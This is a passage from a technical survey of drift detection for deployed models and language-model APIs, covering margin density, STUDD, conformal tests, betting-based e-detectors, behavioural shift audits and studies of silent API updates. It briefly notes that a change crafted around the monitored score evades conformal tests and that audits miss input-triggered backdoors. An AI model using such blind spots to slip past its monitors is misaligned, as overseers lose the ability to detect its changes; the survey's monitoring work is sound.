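Tests on inputs treat all changes alike, whether or not they affect the model's answers. Sethi and Kantardzic proposed instead tracking margin density, the share of cases that fall near a classifier's decision boundary, where it is least certain. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, a case might count as uncertain when the probability of "harmful" is between 25 and 75 percent. The method signals a shift when the share of uncertain cases moves more than a set number of standard deviations, typically two, from its reference value in either direction. A fall matters because a classifier that suddenly becomes certain about everything is also receiving unfamiliar data.

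Sethi and Kantardzic compared margin density with a distance between the old and new inputs, the Hellinger distance, which here runs from 0 to 1. They trained a linear classifier on 500 artificial points and then moved the data in different ways:

| Change in the inputs | Change in error rate (points) | Change in share of uncertain cases (points) | Distance between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature shifts across the boundary | +19 | +43 | 0.33 |
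| Data move away from the boundary | 0 | −4 | 0.58 |
| Data move towards the boundary | +5 | +42 | 0.58 |
| All features shift at once | +50 | −5 | 0.69 |

Margin density does well in the middle two rows. The inputs moved equally far in both, but only the move towards the boundary caused errors, and only that move changed the share of uncertain cases much. In the last row, half the cases became errors, yet the share of uncertain cases barely changed because the points had landed far from the boundary, on the wrong side. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such a shift rare in practice. Missing one is still a serious problem for anyone overseeing an AI system, because a model that is confidently wrong about half its cases can do more damage than one that is often unsure.

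Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *STUDD*, proposed a detector that uses a second model, the student, to imitate the deployed model, the teacher. The student trains on the same inputs as the teacher, but its targets are the teacher's predictions instead of the correct answers. Once both are running, STUDD gives each new case to both models and records whether the student matches the teacher. It then uses the Page–Hinkley test to detect a rise in the student's imitation errors. The student has learned to imitate the teacher only on familiar inputs, so the two should disagree more often when the inputs become unfamiliar.

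In tests on 19 data streams, each alarm triggered the purchase of 500 or 1,000 labels to retrain the model. STUDD worked well on a stream of insect recordings with abrupt changes, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (where 0 is chance-level accuracy and 1 is perfect), against 0.56 for a model that was never updated. A Page–Hinkley test with every correct label also reached 0.79.

On bicycle rental data, however, STUDD raised no alarm, presumably because the student kept imitating a teacher that was wrong. It scored 0.02, while retraining at regular intervals scored 0.33. On gas sensor readings, STUDD did raise alarms, but the retrained model was less accurate (0.32) than one that was never retrained (0.38). Across all the streams, STUDD needed fewer labels than any other detector, but its average accuracy rank was the lowest of the four label-free detectors. It suits an operator who needs to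 avoid false alarms and can tolerate missed changes, which is rarely true of someone monitoring for safety.

### Why pure concept drift is invisible

All these methods share a limit that no cleverer statistic can remove. Let T be any number that a monitor computes from n inputs, such as an MMD or a share of uncertain cases. T may also use the model's predictions, provided the model is fixed, because each prediction is then a function of x. If the inputs are independent, the probability that T exceeds the alarm threshold b is

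P(T > b) = ∫ 1[T(x₁, …, x_n) > b] p(x₁) ⋯ p(x_n) dx₁ ⋯ dx_n,

where 1[·] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The relation between inputs and correct answers, p(y | x), appears nowhere on the right-hand side. If it changes while p(x) stays the same, the probability of an alarm stays the same too. The detector raises alarms exactly as often as it would on a stable stream, however much data it has. When inputs depend on one another, the same argument holds as long as the joint distribution of the whole sequence is unchanged.

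A small change in the inputs can make an alarm only slightly more likely. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. An alarm is an event, so if the distributions of the old and new input sequences are at distance δ, the change can raise the probability of an alarm by at most δ. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, uses this bound to prove that averaging a model's uncertainty over many predictions can't detect a change better than chance when δ is zero.

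Monitors that don't use labels can't detect a change that affects only the labels, so experiments on this limit mostly check that the software doesn't leak labels to the monitors. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) trained a model on loans from 2008 and monitored it on later loans up to 2018, from a dataset of 1.37 million. Four monitors tracked the borrowers' features, the model's risk scores and two measures of its confidence. Solozobov then reversed the recorded outcome, default or repayment, for 3 percent of loans in the first monitored year, rising to 25 percent from the fifth year onward. In every year, each monitor's reading was exactly the same as it had been without the reversals. Adding noise to the features did change the readings, but they were identical whether or not some outcomes were also reversed.

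Sanderink found the same limit with images. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, estimated error averaged over 10,000 images scored 0.955 when the images were corrupted, but exactly 0.500 when only the labels had changed. Sanderink's stock-market data are more informative because the drift arose naturally. For a model that ranked up to 100 US stocks, averages of its uncertainty scored only about 0.55 at separating good days from bad ones. An index based on how earlier rankings had turned out scored 0.72, so outcomes were more useful than immediate uncertainty even though they arrived late.

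Lukats and colleagues state the limit as a consequence of using only the inputs, and did not test for it. Many artificial streams that researchers use to compare detectors change only the rule that assigns the labels. Those streams are useless for testing label-free methods, so Lukats and colleagues had to build two new ones.

The limit applies strictly only when the inputs stay the same. Many real changes alter both the inputs and the correct answers. After an election, people may ask more questions about politics, and a test on the prompts could pick that up even though it can't detect that the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" has changed. Label-free detectors can therefore catch some concept drift through accompanying changes in the inputs, but the size of those changes may not match how much harm the drift does.

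### Blind spots in the choice of score

A monitor that reduces each case to a single score can miss changes even when it has labels. Conformal tests, for example, score how typical each case is and rank that score among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the test accumulates evidence of a change when some ranks become too common. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a large change that no such test can detect with the chosen score.

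The example uses pairs of numbers x and y, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with a correlation of one half between them. The score is p(y | x), the probability density of y given x, which is the best choice for predicting y. When the centre of the data moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the measure of evidence grew beyond 10²⁵⁵. When it moved much further, to (20, 10), the test detected no shift. The second move follows the line on which y normally rises by half a unit for each unit of x, so p(y | x) was unchanged and the scores kept the same distribution.

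Here the inputs changed but their relation to y did not, which is the reverse of pure concept drift, although Solozobov cites it as an instance. The failure did not make the forecasts less accurate, but an operator who wanted to know whether the users had changed would have received the wrong answer.

Hallberg Szabadváry proved the general version in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026). When the data are independent, no conformal test based on a score can detect a change that leaves the score's distribution the same. The proof has the same structure as the one above, with the score in place of x. This is why the embedding monitor misses the shift from headaches to overdoses inside one cluster. Someone who knows which score an operator monitors could also design a change to avoid detection. Monitoring several different scores makes this harder, but it causes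 more false alarms or requires stricter thresholds.

### Alarms for harmless changes

Label-free detectors also raise alarms for changes that do no damage, especially when samples are large. With a million prompts on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reports a change when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds 0.002, which could mean that 50.2 percent of prompts are short instead of 50 percent. The distribution really has changed, but nobody would act on a difference that small. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

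In the loan data, even without any added drift, the measure of change in borrowers' features was at least twice its alarm threshold in every year from 2009, and all four monitors were in alarm every year from 2012. These alarms were correct, because lending had changed a great deal over the decade. But once every monitor was in alarm, the combined warning level could rise no further, even when Solozobov added large amounts of noise.

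In the STUDD experiments, Cerqueira and colleagues also tried a detector that runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each feature and retrains the model when any test detects a change. On 13 of the 19 streams, it needed labels for at least 93 percent of the data. It was the most accurate of the label-free detectors, but it was about as accurate as retraining at fixed intervals, which needs no detector, and needed nearly as many labels.

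An operator can reduce such alarms by setting the threshold on the size of the difference instead of its statistical significance. For example, they could measure the distance between many pairs of ordinary weeks and investigate only when the latest week differs by more than nearly all of those pairs do. Margin density avoids some alarms about harmless changes by ignoring features that the classifier does not use. Neither approach establishes whether a change is harmful, since a small shift towards rare but dangerous requests can matter more than a large shift towards requests for recipes.

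### What changes with a language model

When y is the assistant's response instead of the correct answer, the operator can log it with the prompt, so the proof of invisibility doesn't apply to a change in π_t. If the prompts stay the same but the assistant starts to respond differently, the distribution of prompt–response pairs changes, and a two-sample test on the pairs can detect the change without labels.

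As with the thumbs-down rate, the main difficulty is that a change in the prompts can look like a change in the responses. Suppose an assistant refuses 10 percent of medical questions and 1 percent of everything else. If medical questions rise from 10 to 30 percent of traffic, the overall refusal rate nearly doubles, from 1.9 to 3.7 percent. The operator can check for this by computing the refusal rate within each topic and weighting each rate by the topic's old share of traffic, which gives 1.9 percent again.

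The operator can make a similar check by training one classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones and another to distinguish old prompt–response pairs from new ones. If the first does no better than chance but the second clearly does better, the responses have probably changed.

Both checks are approximate, because prompts can change within a topic and a weak classifier may miss a real difference between the prompts. Hinder and colleagues' point about conditional changes also applies: comparing p(y | x) at two times is hard when the same x seldom recurs. An operator can make x recur by sending the system the same prompts at intervals.

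A student model could also help detect when a provider changes the teacher without notice. In STUDD the teacher is fixed, so a rise in disagreement suggests that the inputs have changed. If the teacher changes, a frozen student still imitates the old version, and the two may begin to disagree even on familiar prompts. For written responses, the comparison would have to measure differences in meaning, since two good answers seldom use the same words.

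Detectors that work without labels cannot establish whether the new responses are worse. Let q be the verdict on a response, good or bad. The distribution of any statistic computed from prompts and responses depends only on p_t(x) and π_t(y | x), not on how q relates to the response. The earlier proof applies here with the pair (x, y) in place of x. If refusals of medical questions rise from 10 to 20 percent, the assistant may have stopped giving dangerous advice about doses, or it may have stopped answering ordinary questions about headaches. The refusal count is the same in both cases. Someone has to read the responses to judge them, but an alarm at least indicates when a few such judgments are worth collecting.

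A judge model, an AI model that scores responses in place of a person, can do some of the reading. But it also computes its scores from x and y, so they reflect quality only to the extent that the judge's standards and knowledge are correct. An assistant that still names the old prime minister after the election gives the same response to the same prompt as before, so a test on the pairs detects no change. A judge whose knowledge stops before the election will mark the answer as correct.

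## Monitoring continuously without accumulating false alarms

A two-sample test with a 5 percent false alarm rate keeps to that rate only if the operator runs it once. Comparing each day's responses with the reference sample means running the test every day. If the tests were independent and nothing changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent.

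False alarms still accumulate when each day's data is added to one growing sample, though more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a stream with a true mean of 0.6 and computed a standard lower confidence bound, which should wrongly exceed the mean 10 percent of the time. The error rate stayed at 10 percent when they checked the bound once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they recomputed the bound as data arrived, the share of streams in which it had exceeded the mean at least once quickly rose above 10 percent.

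An operator could instead divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests, as the Bonferroni correction does. In an endless series of tests, the shares must shrink, for example in proportion to 1/i² for the i-th test. The total then never exceeds 5 percent, but the hundredth test must use a significance level of about 3 in a million. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections make the bounds much looser than necessary because they do not account for how much data the tests share.

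### Testing by betting

A more efficient method measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that something has changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each observation multiplies it by some factor. The bets must be fair, meaning that the factor averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm. For α = 5 percent, the threshold is 20.

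Statisticians call this wealth an e-process. If nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the gambler stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the data. The threshold comes from an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939:

P(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α,

where W_t is the wealth after t observations and P is the probability when nothing has changed. To see why it holds, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. If this happened with a probability above 5 percent, the average wealth at stopping would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which fair bets don't allow. The limit covers the whole future of the stream, so the operator can check after every observation and continue for as long as they like.

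Suppose an operator knows that 10 percent of votes on an assistant's responses are thumbs-downs, and bets that the rate has risen to 15 percent. A thumbs-down multiplies the wealth by 0.15/0.10, or 1.5, and a thumbs-up multiplies it by 0.85/0.90, or 0.944. (CUSUM adds up the logarithms of these factors.) The bet is fair if the rate is still 10 percent, because 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1. If the true rate is 15 percent, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.0122 per vote. At that pace the wealth reaches 20 after about 245 votes.

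A poor choice of bet makes detection slower without causing more false alarms. If the bet is on a rise to 15 percent, a rise to only 12 percent may never trigger the alarm, as with a CUSUM designed for 15 percent. Splitting the wealth among several bets can reduce this problem, and it is valid because an average of e-processes is also an e-process. With half the wealth on 15 percent and half on 30 percent, detecting a rise to 15 percent takes at most about 57 extra votes. Averaging also lets an operator monitor many behaviours under a single 5 percent false-alarm limit. With 100 behaviours, the wealth for one of them must reach 2,000 to trigger the alarm by itself, which takes about 620 votes instead of 245.

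A wrong baseline is more serious. If the true rate was 11 percent all along, the bets slightly favour the gambler, and the limit on the chance of a false alarm rises from 5 to about 19 percent. Methods that estimate the baseline therefore have weaker guarantees. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one of them, E-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues introduced in 2025. It bets on the scores a verifier gives to successive steps of a model's answer, and estimates the odds from earlier answers already labelled correct or incorrect. Its guarantee holds only with high probability over the choice of those answers.

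### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied betting to language models. They had two users in mind: a company that keeps fine-tuning a model it has already tested, and a regulator who has certified a model but can reach it only through an API. Their behavioural shift auditing test works as follows:

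1. The auditor sends the same prompts to the baseline model and the current model.
2. A scoring function gives each response a behaviour score between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. Call the baseline's score b and the current model's score b′.
3. A small neural network φ converts each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5.
4. Each pair of scores multiplies the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
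5. If the wealth reaches 1/α, the auditor reports a change. Otherwise the network trains on all the scores so far, and the auditor continues with the next batch.

Suppose first that ε is zero, so the auditor tolerates no change. If the two models behave alike, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, and the factor averages 1 whatever the network has learned. The auditor must fix the network's bets before using the new scores, because bets chosen using those scores could push the factor's average above 1 even when the models behave alike.

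Suppose the network has learned to output 0.1 for harmless responses and −0.1 for toxic ones. The factor is then 1.2 when only the current model's response is toxic, 0.8 when only the baseline's is, and 1 otherwise. If the first case occurs on 10 percent of prompts and the second on 5 percent, the wealth reaches 20 after about 420 prompts.

The tolerance, ε, applies to the distance between the two models' scores, measured as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the factor averages at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1, so Ville's inequality still limits false alarms. However, the tolerance makes larger changes slower to detect. With a tolerance of 0.0038, which Richter and colleagues used in one experiment, detection in the same example takes about 915 prompts.

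To test the method with zero tolerance, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, by fine-tuning them on unsafe responses. They saved ten versions of each model during fine-tuning and compared them with the original on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Each run used up to 2,000 prompts and a permitted false alarm rate of 5 percent. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80 percent of changes even in the versions closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more.

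When Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, false alarms stayed below 5 percent, or at most one in 24 runs per model. They also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch of 25 prompts, which gave two false alarms in 24 runs for each of two models and none for the third. This is weak evidence against repeated testing, because one would expect more false alarms from up to 160 tests per run. The number was probably low because both samples came from the same prompts, which makes their scores more alike than the test assumes.

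The tolerance experiments used five versions of Llama 3 trained on ordinary tasks such as mathematics or translation. All five became more toxic on average. The most toxic, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version that other developers had deliberately tuned to refuse less. Richter and colleagues set the lowest tolerance, 0.0038, at the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test detected all five versions in every run. As expected, it detected a version less often as the tolerance approached that version's actual distance from the original.

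For one version, the test raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerances, although the change exceeded neither. Three or more false alarms would happen by chance about 12 percent of the time, so this may be bad luck. Or Richter and colleagues may have underestimated the distance. A small network finds only some of the differences between two sets of scores, and their estimates for heavily altered models kept rising until they had used the entire set of prompts. A tolerance of 0.0038 therefore does not correspond to a fixed amount of harm, and an auditor has to choose the tolerance by comparing it with a change that seems acceptable.

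The translation experiment shows how much the test's result depends on that comparison. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance at the change in translation scores from adding worked examples to Llama 3's prompts. The examples raised the small Llama 3's average score only slightly, from 0.168 to 0.177, while the multilingual model Aya scored 0.297. The test distinguished Aya from Llama 3 in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. With larger versions of both models, the examples raised Llama 3's score from 0.079 to 0.121, almost as high as Aya's 0.123. The tolerance was therefore much larger, and the test found no difference in ten runs of up to 600 prompts.

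### Whether to tolerate small changes

There are good reasons to flag any change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that the evidence from an audit expires when a provider replaces the model, even if the bias it found persists. The new model has not passed the same tests as the old one. Training on harmless tasks made Llama 3 more toxic, so even an update that is meant to be harmless can have effects that nobody looked for. A small change in one behaviour score may also be the only visible sign of a large change in something that the auditor does not score.

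However, a test with zero tolerance raises alarms for harmless differences if it is given enough prompts, as label-free detectors do with large samples. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that unnecessary alarms cause delays and make a model considerably more expensive to deploy. An operator who gets alarms every week is also likely to start ignoring them.

A tolerance can hide rare but serious failures. Because φ stays between −0.5 and 0.5, a change that affects fewer than 0.38 percent of responses always falls within a tolerance of 0.0038, even if every affected response goes from harmless to extremely toxic. On a service that gives a million responses a day, that could mean more than 3,000 toxic responses daily. Richter and colleagues note that their test is unsuited to isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only with particular inputs. Even with zero tolerance, the test would miss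 a backdoor if its prompts never included those inputs.

How much behavioural change to tolerate probably depends on what happens after an alarm. If it only triggers a rerun of automated safety tests, false alarms do little harm and zero tolerance makes sense, especially for a regulator who certified a specific version. If it leads to a product being withdrawn or takes up a review team's time, some tolerance is necessary, but severe behaviours need separate tests with little or no tolerance. Richter and colleagues' test can combine several behaviour scores but can't give each its own tolerance, so the auditor would have to run several tests and divide the permitted false alarm rate among them.

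### When the change comes later

An e-process that starts on the first day is slow to detect a change that comes months later. The gambler keeps losing money while the assistant works normally, just as the CUSUM score would keep falling without its floor at zero. If thumbs-downs rise from 10 to 15 percent after 1,000 normal votes, it takes about 1,135 more votes for the gambler's wealth to reach 20.

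Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this problem by starting a new gambler, with a wealth of 1, at every observation. An e-detector adds up the wealth of all the gamblers so far. It doesn't need to store each one separately, because the total follows a simple rule:

M_t = (M_{t−1} + 1) × L_t,

where M_t is the total after observation t and L_t is the factor for that observation. Gamblers who started long ago have lost nearly everything, but those who start around the time of the change have most of their money left.

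After t observations the gamblers have contributed t units, and because the bets are fair, their expected total is at most t. Similarly, their expected total when the alarm sounds is at most the average number of observations up to that point. With a threshold of 10,000, a false alarm therefore takes at least 10,000 observations on average. This limits how often false alarms happen, whereas Ville's inequality limits the chance that one ever happens.

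Shin and colleagues also describe a version that keeps the stricter limit by starting later gamblers with less money, so that the starting amounts never total more than 1. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. In the table below, gambler j in this version starts with 1/(j(j+1)). All the delays are for thumbs-downs that rise from 10 to 15 percent and arrive at exactly those average rates.

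| Method | Limit on false alarms | Delay after 1,000 normal votes | Delay after 10,000 normal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gambler | 5% chance of ever having one | 1,135 | 9,150 |
| New gamblers with shrinking stakes | 5% chance of ever having one | 940 | 1,330 |
| E-detector | At least 10,000 votes apart on average | 330 | 330 |

The e-detector is usually the better choice for a service that runs for years, because operators can tolerate an occasional false alarm but not a detection delay that keeps growing.

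E-detectors also work without a precise formula for the data. Shin and colleagues applied one to the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team had been losing by at least one point on average. It detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. Behaviour scores between 0 and 1 are also bounded, so the same approach suits them.

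*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adapts e-detectors to a single stream of text or images. The method compares each new case with a calibration set, a small sample from before any change, and learns from past data which differences to bet on. In one version, a language model reads the stream and proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share of reviews mentioning the atmosphere from 52 to 88 percent, this version detected the change sooner than monitors that measured a fixed feature of the text.

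They also tested the method on notes that an AI scribe drafted in a hospital's rheumatology department, along with the clinicians' edits, from before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors again detected the change much sooner than the fixed ones. The questions indicated that clinicians had less need to reorganise the drafts or cut irrelevant text after the update, so the alarm signalled an improvement.

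A calibration set of 30 cases was enough to control false alarms in these experiments, but the proof applies only in the limit of an infinitely large set. With 30 cases, the estimated frequency of a feature that appears in 10 percent of notes has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. An operator who needs false alarms to be very rare should probably collect more cases.

### Conformal test martingales and WATCH

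The conformal tests described earlier, which rank how typical each new case is among the previous ones, don't need a known baseline. These tests, called conformal test martingales, check whether the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) turn each rank into a number p, the share of scores so far that are lower, and bet that low values of p will be too common. One simple bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, so a score lower than nearly all the others, with p = 0.02, multiplies it by 1.48.

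Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched the stream to red wines. With a threshold of 100, a test based on a random forest's prediction errors took a median of 70 wines to detect the switch. When the test ignored whether the prediction was too high or too low, it took 222. Another test used no quality ratings, only how far each wine's chemistry lay from the nearest training example. It took just 29 wines because red and white wines differ greatly in chemistry.

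Conformal tests compare new data with the stream's own past, so they don't detect a fault that is present from the first observation. Podkopaev and Ramdas confirmed this in simulations and also found that the tests often missed slow drift and reacted similarly to harmful and harmless drift. If a change lasts long enough, the new data become normal and the wealth can stop growing. Vovk and colleagues recommend restarting the bets, as an e-detector does, so that losses during a stable period don't delay a later alarm.

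*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) modifies conformal tests to ignore mild covariate shift. A second conformal test monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new inputs. If users begin to ask more algebra questions, for example, WATCH compares the new errors mainly with earlier errors on algebra. An alarm then means that the relation between inputs and labels has changed (concept drift), or that the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to work. If the inputs-only test has detected nothing, WATCH attributes the alarm to concept drift.

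On medical spending data with a harmless covariate shift, an ordinary conformal test raised an alarm and WATCH did not. But WATCH's limit on false alarms depends on correct weights, which it has to estimate from data. Early versions of the paper also omitted a necessary condition on how each observation may depend on earlier ones, and Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with only three observations. The condition holds in the setting of their experiments, so the experimental results still stand. WATCH's diagnosis of what changed is less certain than its alarm, because an inputs-only test can miss a change that its score doesn't capture.

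### Tracking harm directly

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that whether a change is harmful matters more than whether it affects the inputs or the labels. Their method, risk tracking, monitors the model's average loss, such as its error rate. It uses a labelled sample collected before deployment to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's original loss. It then computes a lower confidence bound on the loss since deployment, which remains valid however often the operator checks it. The method raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance. Suppose the model got 10 percent of the earlier sample wrong, with a margin of 2.5 percentage points, and the operator tolerates a rise of 5 points. The alarm comes when the operator can be confident that the error rate since deployment is above 17.5 percent.

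This tolerance is much easier to interpret than a distance between score distributions. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred, moved or scribbled on images of handwritten digits and tested for a rise of 10 percentage points in a classifier's error rate. Moving the digits was the only alteration that consistently caused an alarm, although it was arguably the least harmful to a person reading them. A test for any change in the images would probably have reacted to all three.

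Under gradual drift, the method monitors the average loss since deployment, so a long period of low loss can mask a recent increase. If a model gets 10 percent of its first 10,000 cases wrong and 20 percent after that, the average takes another 10,000 cases to reach 15 percent. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at each observation, which limits the average frequency of false alarms instead of the probability of ever having one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves that a related method has a shorter expected detection delay when the increase in loss is larger.

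Prinster and colleagues compared risk tracking with WATCH on three datasets in which the relation between inputs and labels changed. When both methods limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent, WATCH took 116 to 190 cases to detect the change, and risk tracking took 537 to 803. When both limited only the average frequency of false alarms, the gap nearly disappeared on two datasets (102 cases for WATCH against 111 for risk tracking, and 156 against 154) but remained on the third (143 against 193). The researchers set risk tracking's tolerance to zero, which removes its main advantage, the ability to ignore small increases in error. An operator who wants that ability may reasonably accept a longer delay.

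### Labels and dependence

The methods differ in whether they need correct labels and in what they assume about the data before a change:

| Method | Correct labels needed? | Assumption when nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural shift auditing | No, but it needs behaviour scores and the baseline model's responses | Score pairs are independent and any difference is within the tolerance |
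| E-detector | Only if the monitored quantity is an error or loss | Each bet is fair, given everything seen so far |
| Zhou and colleagues' monitor | No | Cases are independent and resemble the calibration set |
| Conformal test martingale | Only if its score uses them | Observations are exchangeable |
| WATCH | Yes | The relation between inputs and labels is fixed and the weights are correct |
| Risk tracking | Yes, though they can arrive late or for only some cases | Losses are independent and their average is within the tolerance |

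If risk tracking uses labels for only some cases, those cases should be a random sample, because labels that come mainly from complaints would make the error rate look too high. The behaviour scores in an audit don't need to be perfect. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to the toxicity scores, detection took more prompts but eventually reached the same rate. A scoring function whose standards change over time is a bigger problem, because the test could flag its drift as a change in the model.

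The limits on false alarms can fail when observations depend on one another. In the thumbs-down example, eight thumbs-downs in a row multiply the wealth by 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, which is enough to raise an alarm. Such a run is extremely rare if votes are independent and 10 percent of them are thumbs-down, but a single annoyed user can easily produce one.

In the thumbs-down example, betting requires only that the chance of a thumbs-down on the next vote, given all earlier votes, never exceeds 10 percent. The votes need not be independent. Shin and colleagues' guarantee on the time between false alarms also holds for dependent data under similar conditions. The annoyed user violates the condition, because after several thumbs-downs from the same person, the next vote is much more likely to be another. Exchangeability fails more easily. Even a regular difference between weekdays and weekends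 violates it, and Xie considers it difficult to justify for deployed language models, partly because users adapt to earlier responses.

An operator can reduce the problem by combining each user's daily votes into a single observation, though this leaves fewer observations. The operator can also use a separate baseline for weekend bets. An auditor has an easier task, because they can draw prompts at random and send each one in a fresh conversation, so that one response does not affect the next. The results then apply only to the kinds of prompt the auditor chose, which may differ from what users send.

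## Detecting that the model behind an API has changed

A customer who suspects that a provider has changed its model can send the same prompts every day and compare the responses. This keeps the distribution of prompts, p_t(x), constant, so any systematic difference between two days' responses must come from π_t, which covers both the model and the software that serves it. The comparison needs no labels, user traffic or help from the provider, so a researcher or regulator can do it too.

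Most models word their answers differently each time, so one response from each day is not enough. The tester has to collect several responses to each prompt on each occasion and apply a two-sample test.

### Why version names are not enough

Repeated testing is necessary because a model's name does not guarantee its behaviour. Some names are aliases for whichever version the provider currently recommends, while others refer to snapshots, which are supposed to stay fixed. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that all nine providers it examined offer versioned names, but only five document snapshots that customers can rely on, and only two publish which snapshot each alias points to. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024.

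Behaviour can change a great deal under the same API alias. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Snapshots are safer, but their behaviour can change too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic says it does not update. Between June and August, the model began to refuse two veterinary questions. Two questions are weak evidence, but a provider can change the safety filter around a model without changing the model itself. *Auditing a Moving Target* repeated an audit after a year, using the same model identifier. In both audits, the model invested more in start-ups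 whose founders had attended elite universities, but the difference in the second was about four fifths of that in the first.

OpenAI has also returned a system fingerprint with each response, a code meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, four of them dated snapshots, over two months and collected 69,600 codes. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code appeared on as much as a fifth of a name's responses. An alarm for every new code would therefore be useless, and the codes don't show whether the model's behaviour has changed.

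### The 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions

The best-known study of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same prompts. On one task, deciding whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

GPT-4's June version called about 99 percent of the numbers composite (not prime). Half of the 1,000 numbers were composite, so calling nearly all of them composite gives an accuracy of about 50 percent. The prompt told the model to think step by step, but the June version usually replied with one word, and its average response was 4 characters, down from 638 in March. The instruction to think step by step had raised accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 percent in March but made almost no difference in June.

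In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed many readers' conclusion that the study proved GPT-4 had become less capable. The first version of the study had used 500 primes and no composites, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent. When they tested 500 composites, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. They concluded that the model's default guess had changed, and saw no evidence that it had lost any ability. They distinguish capabilities, which a model acquires in expensive initial training, from behaviour, which developers adjust cheaply and often through fine-tuning.

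The 84.0 percent figure comes from a later revision, in which Chen and colleagues added 500 composites of their own. The two sets of composites probably gave different results because Narayanan and Kapoor's was much harder. They used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95 percent of composites have a factor below 30 and more than half are even. The March version apparently recognised easy composites but guessed "prime" for hard ones.

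The revised study shows that the June version did worse on the same prompt, but a different prompt might have recovered the old performance. The results for code are similarly ambiguous. The June version of GPT-4 tended to add other text around its programs, which counted as a failure because the test required output that would run unaltered. James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

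Repeated prompts therefore measure behaviour, and a change in behaviour can matter even if no ability is lost. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that software built on a model can break when the model starts to format its answers differently. OpenAI had labelled the study's two snapshots as different versions, so the study was not a method for detecting unannounced changes. It also had no formal test of whether a difference was larger than chance would produce. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the study's closest equivalent to a control was a measurement of how often a version gave a different answer when asked again. The rates were 2.8 and 7.0 percent.

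### Comparing the text of responses

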